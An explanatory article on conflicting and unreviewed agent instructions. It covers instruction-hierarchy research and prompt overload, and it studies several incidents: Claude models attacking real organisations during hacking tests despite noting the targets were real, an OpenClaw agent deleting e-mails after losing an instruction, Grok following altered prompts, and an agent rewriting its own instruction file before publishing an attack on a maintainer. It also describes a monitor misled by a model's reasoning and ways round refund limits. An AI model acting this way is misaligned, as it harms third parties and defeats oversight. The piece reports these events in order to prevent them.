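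The results don't give a general figure for how much prompt text matters, because the effect varies with the model and with what is measured. Operators who want a figure for their own agent have to compare prompts on their own tasks, and repeat the comparison when the model changes.

None of these experiments measured the effect of text that an operator had overlooked, because the researchers knew about the text they were testing. The model receives the same words whether or not anyone has read them, so there is no reason to expect an unread instruction to have less effect. But the shop's owner can't test the effect of removing the supplier's sentence until she knows it exists.

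## What does an agent do when its instructions conflict or are too many?

Once the kitchenware shop owner has found the supplier's sentence, she knows that her agent has conflicting instructions about the $80 kettle. Her system prompt tells it to ask a member of staff, but the tool description tells it to refund the customer. Model developers mainly address such conflicts by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority for instructions from different sources.

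### How models learn to rank instructions

Researchers at OpenAI proposed this approach in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt no more weight than text from a stranger, so someone could take over an e-mail assistant by hiding a line in an e-mail. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then the model's earlier outputs, and tool results last.

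The researchers taught the model this ranking with two kinds of example. When a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher one, the model learned to follow both. For instance, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When the instructions conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed. In this first version, they trained the model to ignore every instruction in a tool result.

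After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63%. It also became over 30% more robust to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), even though the training examples had not included any. However, the training also made it sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests.

Later work has extended the training. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for teaching the hierarchy to frontier models, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method for a hierarchy with five levels. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can still give too much weight to a user's request.

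OpenAI's Model Spec names five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. An operator's system prompt belongs to the developer level, above the user level. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users. It compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions an employee would follow without asking why.

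### Two instructions of the same rank

Ranking roles can't settle a conflict between two instructions in the same role. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that current methods give equal authority to all text in the same type of message. But an agent's system message may contain text from several writers whom the operator trusts to different degrees.

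The developer therefore needs another rule. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to lean towards the more cautious of two conflicting operator instructions. In the shop's case, that would mean asking a member of staff. Zhang and colleagues gave each instruction a numbered tag and told the model to follow the lower-numbered one in a conflict. They tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels, and placed all the conflicting instructions in the same message.

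Even the best models completed fewer than half of the tasks correctly, and accuracy fell as the number of priority levels rose. GPT-5.4 scored about 40%. Changing only how the prompt displayed the priorities lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. The test was strict, since a model failed a task if it broke any instruction that should have taken priority, but the test's prompts ranked instructions more explicitly than most real prompts do.

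### Position, role and label

A system prompt normally comes first, has its own role and reads like a policy. If a model ignores it, any of these features could be responsible. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated their effects by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing how it reached the model.

Claude Opus 5 wrote the 1,080 scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. Each contains a task and up to five instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. In one scenario, each instruction gives a different way to capitalise the names in a data file. In others, the instructions conflict over which tool to call first, where to save a file, what order to do three steps in, or whether to refuse an action. The instructions arrive as an operator's policy, a project's configuration, a user's message, a tool result or a saved memory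 note. The researchers varied the instructions' order, role and label, and whether they appeared in the same message. A program scored the replies.

The study tested 14 models that anyone can download, with 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters. Twelve were Alibaba's Qwen models, each run both with and without written reasoning before the answer. The other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which always reason. These 26 configurations produced nearly 1.9 million replies. The table gives the range across each family, as a percentage of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

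| Which instruction won | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first of two, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| The first of two, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| The operator's, sent first, against a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When two instructions were in the same message, the first usually won in every configuration. When they were in separate messages, the later one won in 16 of the 26 configurations. The operator's policy lost most of its conflicts in every Qwen model, even though it was in the system message. It did better in gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, but some of that advantage came from leaving out replies in which the model took no action. With those replies included, the operator's policy won 35% of the time in the smaller gpt-oss model and 51% in the larger one.

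When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models were less likely to follow an operator's policy over a conflicting instruction if the policy was in the real system message than if it was labelled text in a user message. The policy was at the start of the prompt in both cases. The drop appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The role itself may not be the cause. These models' chat formats also put tool definitions in the system or developer message, so changing the role also moved the policy relative to those definitions. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

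Qwen 3 and gpt-oss followed the policy more often when it was sent after the competing instruction, but Qwen 3 still followed it more than half the time in only 3 of 10 configurations. Placing each instruction inside longer, realistic text reduced how often gpt-oss followed the operator's instruction by 15 to 30 points and moved Qwen's results in both directions. Forecasts of conflicts among three or five instructions improved in every configuration when they accounted for whether an instruction came before or after the task.

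These figures may not carry over to commercial models, which the study did not test. Most of its instructions were also one line long, while a real system prompt may explain and repeat a policy. But the shop's owner still has reason to check where the harness puts the supplier's sentence. In her agent's prompt, the tool descriptions come before the system prompt. If the harness joins them in one message, the supplier's sentence is in the position where the tested models usually followed the instruction.

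### Conflicts with users and tool results

Many models find conflicts between instructions of different ranks easier to handle. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, including 365 without a conflict. In some scenarios, a user asked for something the system prompt prohibited. In others, a tool result contained an instruction that interfered with the user's task.

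Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time and the user's task over a tool result 69.6% of the time. Models that did well on one did not always do well on the other. Adding warnings to the prompt helped only some models.

When user instructions conflicted with the system prompt, models most often broke the rules restricting which tools they could call. For an operator, this is the most worrying detail, because a rule that reserves large refunds for staff is similar. However, the averages include weak models, and an operator who chose a model near the top of the range would see far fewer failures.

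Earlier results were lower. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, wrote 239 test messages for 14 system prompts based on real ones. Some messages fitted the system prompt and others conflicted with it, but none used technical tricks to confuse the model. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the tests and o3-mini, a reasoning model, passed 83.3%. Further training with realistic examples raised a small Llama model's score from 47.3% to 66.9%, so a low score isn't necessarily permanent.

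### Do models report a conflict?

An agent that noticed a contradiction could ask the operator which instruction to follow. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both noticing the contradiction and asking about it. It took 100 detailed writing requests and added constraints that contradicted existing ones, such as asking for at least ten sentences in an e-mail that had to have exactly five.

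When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, strong models usually gave the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when the models were given the requests to carry out, most replies didn't mention the conflict. With one or two conflicts in a request, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged conflicts most often, but still in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a resolution itself in 9%.

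Laddha and colleagues found that models reported conflicts even less often in their agent scenarios. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% flagged or hedged the conflict in any configuration. They searched for set phrases, so they may have missed some warnings.

A prompt can tell the model to look for conflicts and ask about them. With such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the contradictory requests in ConInstruct, but also on 40% of the requests without contradictions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 82% and 28%. An agent that stopped to ask about 40% of ordinary requests would be much less useful.

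The two studies found opposite effects of order. Laddha and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow the first of two conflicting constraints in a message, while He and colleagues found that they were more likely to follow the later one. The studies used different models and tasks, so an operator can't rely on either rule without testing their own agent.

### How compliance falls as instructions accumulate

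An agent can also fail to follow instructions that don't conflict. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of an adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules, each requiring certain text under certain conditions. The pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the rules accumulated. The real system prompts they collected contained an average of 5.1 such rules.

Suppose an agent has 20 rules and keeps each one 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that it keeps them all is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

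0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The agent would therefore break at least one rule in about a third of its replies. With 50 rules, it would keep them all only 36% of the time. The same arithmetic helps explain the low scores that Zhang and colleagues reported. Their coding tasks averaged six instructions, and a model that satisfied each one 86% of the time would satisfy all six only 40% of the time.

Some instructions are harder to follow than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured GPT-4o's success rate on single instructions at 98% for including given keywords, 81% for a character limit and 73% for a sentence limit.

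Failures may not be independent either, because a reply that goes badly wrong may break many rules at once. The agent would keep all 20 rules in 98% of replies if the failures all happened in the same replies, but in only 60% if no two failures ever happened together. If failures are independent, the figure falls between these limits.

The calculation also assumes that each rule's success rate stays at 98% as others are added. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that adding instructions creates more tension and conflict, which helps explain why performance falls. A request for a short answer and a request for full detail may each be easy to follow alone but hard to follow together. If two rules contradict each other, no reply can follow both, so multiplying their separate success rates gives the wrong answer.

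IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, measures the decline with much longer lists by asking a model to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them, according to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research. Some reasoning models stayed almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while other models lost accuracy steadily from the start. An operator whose prompt is near such a threshold could cause a sudden drop in accuracy by adding a few harmless-looking lines.

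In an experiment, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a list of word substitutions to make in meaningless text, so that the rules were unrelated and equally hard. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the substitutions correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. This test measures the effect of the number of rules more cleanly than a real prompt would, but a shop's rules vary in difficulty and most apply only to some customers.

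*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the format and position of lists of 10 to 160 rules. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every reply from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of the list's format or position. *AGENTIF* (2025), which uses instructions from real agent applications, also found that models generally performed worse with longer instructions and more constraints. It recommends splitting a task into parts with shorter instructions.

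However, Laddha and colleagues found no consistent effect across model families when they varied the number of instructions from 2 to 12, although they used only ten sets. Also, many of the models in the longer tests are old. Newer ones may follow more rules, but an operator would need to measure how many.

### Instructions lost in a summary

A model can gradually stop following an instruction that is still in its prompt. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov describes, compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% over a 50-turn conversation. The harness can also remove an instruction altogether when it shortens a long conversation, a process called compaction. The summary may record what the agent has done but omit a one-line limit on what it may do next. The next call contains only the shortened version, so the model no longer receives the limit and an instruction hierarchy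 can't preserve it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described how she had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent, to her e-mail and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to take no action until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and Willison quotes her as saying that it "triggered compaction. During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting e-mails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on.

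Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A commenter suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had removed every such line she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but might have missed one. If she did, an unread instruction could have contributed to the deletions.

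Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", because those messages were new. The harness may not have passed them to the model in time, or the model may have ignored them. The extent of the damage is unclear. A speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent had deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that it reportedly tried to delete her e-mails.

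The refund agent could lose an instruction in the same way. If an employee tells it during a long chat to stop refunding kettles until she has inspected the returns, a later summary might leave that instruction out. The $50 limit is safer because it is in the system prompt, which the harness adds separately to each call. Staff could put the new instruction there too, but that would give the model one more rule to attend to alongside the others.

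### Can a capable model be left to sort it out?

The evidence partly supports the idea that a sufficiently capable model will resolve contradictions sensibly. The best configuration in IH-Benchmark complied 97.8% of the time, and strong models can usually detect a conflict when asked. Written reasoning also helped most of the Qwen models follow explicit priorities. The largest Qwen 3.5 model chose the higher-priority instruction 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it.

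But much of this success comes from cases where the right answer is clear. In the kettle case, the model may not have been told that the supplier wrote one sentence and the shop wrote the other. It also has no information about whether the owner connected the refund tool because she wanted a more generous policy. A new employee would have the same problem, but would probably ask. The models in these studies usually chose an instruction without reporting it, and the order or format of the text could affect the choice.

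The owner might therefore notice no problem while the agent refunds some kettles and refers others to staff. Mason found contradictions even in the prompts of major coding agents, so a prompt from a well-known vendor can still be inconsistent. More capable models may make fewer bad choices, but removing the supplier's sentence, or stating that the shop's limit overrides it, is easier than relying on the model to guess correctly every time.

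### Prompt text and enforced permissions

Even a clear, consistent prompt only makes an action more or less likely, because a model generates its reply from probabilities that depend on its training and on all the text it is given. Mu and colleagues note that developers don't program a system prompt's priority directly. The model learns it from examples, so that priority can fail in situations the examples didn't cover.

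Wallace and colleagues compared a model with no hierarchy to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. Their solution was to train the model to follow a hierarchy, but training only makes the model more likely to respect a restriction. An operating system enforces restrictions in code, so a program that lacks permission to open a file is blocked.

An enforced permission is a check in the software that carries out the agent's actions. In the shop's case, it could work like this:

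1. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, $80.
2. The payment software compares the amount with the $50 limit.
3. Because $80 is higher, the software holds the refund and notifies a member of staff.
4. The software pays only after that person approves the refund through a channel the agent can't use.

The model might still try to refund the kettle because of the supplier's sentence, the memory note or a persuasive customer, but the money would not leave the account. Compaction would not remove the check either, because the check isn't part of the conversation. Yue's agent could not have deleted anything if its e-mail access had been read-only.

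The difference matters most when an agent handles many cases. If the shop receives 1,000 requests above $50 in a year and the agent respects the limit 98% of the time, it will pay 20 of them without approval, while a correctly coded check would stop all 20.

Such a check can fail if it is poorly defined. If the limit applies to each payment, the agent could refund the kettle in two payments of $40, so the software should add up all refunds on an order. The agent might also get around the limit if it has another tool that issues store credit. The staff member could also approve every request without looking at it.

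Many instructions can't become permissions. Software can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't reliably judge whether an apology sounds sincere or whether the agent has described the returns policy fairly. The shop still depends on the prompt for instructions like these.

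## Which failures have been traced to instructions nobody checked?

The loud kettle refund is an invented example, but companies and individuals have traced several real failures to text in a prompt. Anthropic gave its models a false statement about the environment they were working in. Changes to the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, went live without proper review. An agent called MJ Rathbun worked from an instruction file it could rewrite.

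An instruction can match what an agent did without having caused it. It can help to know that the behaviour began when someone added the instruction and ended when someone removed it. Rerunning the agent without the instruction (an ablation) gives better evidence, but few of the people who investigated these cases could do that.

### A false statement about internet access

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations while the company was testing the models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic wrote the prompts, and an outside company, Irregular,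 built the environment.

The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But some machines in the environment had a live connection, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

Anthropic, the operator, wrote the sentence itself but failed to check whether it was true, so this was not an unread instruction in the usual sense. Irregular could have tested the connection, but neither company knew it was open. The kitchenware shop's owner would make a similar mistake if she wrote in her system prompt that the refund tool was in test mode and paid out no money, when the supplier had already switched it to live payments.

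OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, four of them at the same organisation. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by the time of its disclosure, and neither had noticed anything.

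Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor measure of how dangerous the false statement was, because Anthropic did not report how many of the runs had an open connection. If only a few hundred did, the rate among them would be far higher.

In September, Anthropic raised the total to four incidents in seven runs. The July search had missed some transcripts, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside system. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

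### How the models reacted

The four runs against one organisation used Claude Opus 4.7. After failing to find the flag in the simulated network, the model came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target and attacked that company instead. In all four runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, then continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Beforehand, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

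An unreleased research model also attacked a real company. Late in the run, it recognised that the company had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped. The early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by mistake and tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

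All four models received the false statement, but they behaved differently from one another once there were signs that their targets were real, so the statement can't be the whole cause. The comparison is loose, though, because the models were also working on different tasks.

### Did the false statement cause the attacks?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had been told there was no internet and so treated what they found as part of the exercise. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm.

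The view changed because Anthropic's researchers read the models' written reasoning more thoroughly, used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and ran replays. In a replay, they restarted a recorded run partway through, changed some of the text and let the model continue. This resembles an ablation, except that they usually added text instead of removing it. Anthropic is less certain of the replays than of its reading of the reasoning, but the replays test the effect of particular wording more directly.

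| Model | Text added to the replay | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the test environment about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A direct statement that a host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before its next action | Stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 0% without it |
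| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Engaged the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without it |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target's system forbidding access | Engaged it in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never engaged it |

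The results for Mythos 5 weaken the idea that it was simply misinformed. When the researchers added signs of a real internet just before it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way. They also showed the results it had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

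However, the false statement may have contributed. Only a direct contradiction changed the model's behavior, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. The instruction hierarchy ranks an operator's prompt above a tool result, but here the prompt was wrong and the tool results were right. If training in that hierarchy also makes a model slow to doubt facts in its prompt, a false statement from the operator would be unusually hard to correct. This is a conjecture that the replays don't test.

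For Opus 4.7, the missing limit seems to have mattered more than the false statement. The model had already identified the company as real, so further evidence of that made no difference. It had acted as if it was allowed to attack anything it could reach, and it mostly stopped when given text that ruled this out.

The research model's original prompt left out something different, a clear way to end the task. The model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a description of the exercise that was accurate at the start could become false during a run. When the researchers added permission to end the task if the environment had failed, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

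The replays also undercut the most hopeful part of the July disclosure, that the newest model had stopped by itself. When the researchers replayed that moment, the research model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

### Would a better prompt have been enough?

In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The reminder experiment casts some doubt on this. The reminder's effect on Mythos 5 fell from 90% to 55% after a single turn, and the original run contained almost 1,900 actions, so a limit in the opening prompt would soon have been far back in the context. But the replays began after the model had committed to a plan, and a limit present from the start might have kept it from forming one.

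Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. These rates probably overstate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke misconduct. The models also took such actions only after correctly reasoning that something about the situation was fake. Even so, stating the scope clearly did not prevent the harmful actions, and the choice of model made a large difference.

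Training is the main rival explanation for Mythos 5's behavior. Anthropic had prepared impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, a decision it now calls a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. However, Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

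This kind of failure can also happen without a misconfigured connection. In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

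A later Anthropic test, Siren, used routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, while several newer models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Spelling out the rules of the environment also reduced attempts to go beyond it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own models. The researchers relied heavily on other language models to classify the results and could not check every classification by hand. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report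 on Anthropic of 5 November 2026 covered the company's use of AI in research and was not part of the incident investigation.

### Three changes to Grok's prompt

In Anthropic's tests, the text was in place from the start of each run. The Grok failures began when xAI changed the instructions of a chatbot that was already answering the public. Grok replies to users on X, Musk's social network, so anyone can see its mistakes.

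In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that Grok had briefly refused to use such sources. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an employee made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI reversed the change after users complained.

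The evidence that this text affected Grok is strong, although nobody published a test with the text removed. The instruction is explicit, the behaviour matched it, and the company confirmed both. The dispute is about who was responsible, which does not affect whether the instruction worked. Babuschkin blamed a new employee from OpenAI who had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, and he denied that Musk was involved. Outsiders have only his word for this.

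Babuschkin also argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read the prompt. That openness led to a quick correction, but it could not replace having a colleague read the change before release, since the public could only find the line after it had gone live.

On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts that users had asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name. The broadcaster CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

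xAI explained that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one had got around it. xAI promised additional checks, a monitoring team working around the clock and publication of its prompts.

The sudden start and the same topic appearing in answer after answer point to an added instruction. Users' questions had nothing to do with South Africa, so the pattern would be hard to explain by what they asked. But xAI did not publish the text, and VentureBeat noted that the company had given no details of what had changed or how the change got through. Without the wording, outsiders can't run an ablation. They also can't tell whether the change was a political act, an employee's protest or an experiment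 that went wrong.

Grok's own explanations aren't good evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true. CNBC got the answer that nobody had programmed Grok to promote the claim, and a user later got the answer that a rogue employee had altered its prompts.

The most serious failure came on 8 July 2025, when Grok's account on X praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI took the bot offline that afternoon, after users had posted many examples of its replies. Four days later, xAI said that an update to the code supplying the bot's instructions had restored old instructions the company no longer used. They were active for about 16 hours.

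xAI ran ablations to find which lines were responsible, and it named three. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply as a human would and keep the exchange engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to go along with extremist posts in a conversation when it should have refused.

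This is the best evidence of cause in the three Grok cases, but xAI released only its conclusion. Without the rates, outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether all three were needed. Another possible cause is a line xAI had added to Grok's published prompt a few days earlier, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July. Some users were also deliberately provoking the bot. xAI maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but a different model might have refused to write the same posts under the same instructions.

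The three lines might not alarm a reviewer, since many companies want a chatbot that is direct and matches its user's tone. The lines became dangerous when the assembled prompt also contained hostile posts.

### An instruction file the agent could rewrite

People wrote and changed Grok's instructions, but an agent allowed to edit its own context files can change its instructions without involving anyone else.

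In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, and later an apology. Its operator came forward anonymously a few days afterwards. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's main instruction file.

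The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software that deleted Summer Yue's e-mails. A file called SOUL.md describes an OpenClaw agent's character. Here, the file began by telling the agent that it was important and a "scientific programming God". It told the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", it added, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you."

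The file also set some limits in what it called the "only real rule", which told the agent not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information, but allowed everything else. The agent had to reconcile this rule with the instructions to push back, and the file gave neither priority.

Near the end, the file told the agent to read and update its files because they were its memory, and the last line let it update the description as it learned who it was. OpenClaw's default file also tells agents to edit it. A sentence the agent writes in one session can therefore become a standing instruction in the next. An agent that has spent a session arguing with maintainers might add a line about holding its ground, which would make further arguments more likely. No step requires a person's approval. The file did tell the agent to inform the user of any change, but the model could fail to follow that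 instruction too.

Nobody has established who wrote which lines. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. Shambaugh thought some lines sounded human, including the one about free speech, which misspells "amendment", while others resembled text written by a model. In a post about its configuration, the agent wrote that it had written the file, then added, "Or maybe it was written for me."

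SOUL.md was a text file on a machine the operator controlled, so they could have opened it at any time. According to their statement, they supervised the agent very little. They sent replies of five to ten words, and when the agent reported comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking. They had told it to blog frequently so they could follow its work without receiving messages. The operator said they did not order the attack or review the post before it was published. When the agent passed on the criticism, they told it to act more professionally.

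The published statement includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out "not", since the clause stands between two denials. Either way, the statement comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their role. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also points out that the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why.

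Shambaugh gave his own odds for what happened:

- He put 75% on the agent having written and published the post without direction. It was active for 59 hours without a break, and it produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them. The posts also had the marks of machine writing, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different voice.
- He put 20% on the operator having ordered the attack or approved it. The operator could have invented the statement and the file, and the only records of what the agent did come from GitHub, the site where it submitted its code.
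- He put 5% on there having been no autonomous agent, with a person writing the post or prompting a chatbot for it. He cited a study estimating that people were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network intended for AI agents.

These estimates come from the man attacked in the post, although he also sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation. They concern whether the agent acted without direction, which is a narrower question than whether SOUL.md was to blame. An agent acting without direction could have produced the attack for other reasons, such as the model's training or the instruction to keep blogging.

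Rerunning the agent without the combative lines could distinguish between these possibilities, but no one appears to have done this. An exact test may be impossible because the operator switched between models from several companies and has not revealed which one wrote the post.

The text itself only moderately supports the idea that the file led to the attack. Shambaugh thought the lines fit what the agent did, but he was struck most by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. If files like this often led to attacks, there should be many more known cases, unless most go unreported. The file may have raised the chance of an attack while leaving it unlikely.

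Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote some lines, the agent added or changed others, and the operator only loosely monitored the result.

### What would have caught them?

A careful reader would have had very different chances of preventing these failures.

| Case | What a reader could have found beforehand | What reading would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | No limits on where to search, and no clear way to give up | That the machines had internet access |
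| Grok, February 2025 | The instruction to ignore certain sources | Probably nothing important |
| Grok, May 2025 | Probably the political instruction, though its wording is unknown | Probably nothing important |
| Grok, July 2025 | The old lines, but only in the assembled prompt | How the lines would work in a hostile conversation |
| MJ Rathbun | The combative lines and the permission to edit the file | Whether the agent would act on them, and any later edits |

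Reading the instructions before release would have helped most with the February and May changes to Grok. Each was a fairly direct instruction to do what the chatbot then did, so one colleague with the power to block it could probably have stopped it. xAI had a review process in May, but better reviewers would not have solved the problem because an employee could release a change without going through review.

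In the July failure, a reviewer who checked only the current prompt file would have missed lines that the code restored when the program ran. Reading the assembled prompt would have revealed those lines, but the reviewer might still have approved them, because a prompt's effects aren't always clear from its text. Anthropic found this in April 2026 with a word limit its own staff had added to Claude Code.

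The agent MJ Rathbun could edit its own instruction file, so its operator would have had to read it repeatedly to catch changes. Comparing the file with a saved copy would have shown any new lines in minutes, and making it read-only would have kept the agent from changing it. Neither step would have stopped the agent from publishing an attack. Preventing that would have required someone to approve each post.

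Anthropic's false statement, "You have no internet access," is the clearest case of an error that nobody could have found just by reading the prompt. Someone had to try to reach an outside address from the test environment. Trying only from the machine where the model started could have missed the problem, because the research model got out through the machines it was meant to attack, so the check would have to cover every machine the model could reach.

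Some statements also need checking while the agent works. The research model's target, for example, was available when the run began but gone a day later. By contrast, the command that should have let the early Opus 4.6 quit never worked, which a single trial run would have revealed.

A model that monitors the agent can fail too, because it may accept the same false premise. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which used a language model to look for dangerous conduct, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. The monitor had read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

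An operator can also make a statement true instead of checking it repeatedly. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models might still have tried to reach outside systems, but they would have failed. The shop's owner could likewise give the agent access to a test account with no money in it, rather than only telling it that the payments aren't real.

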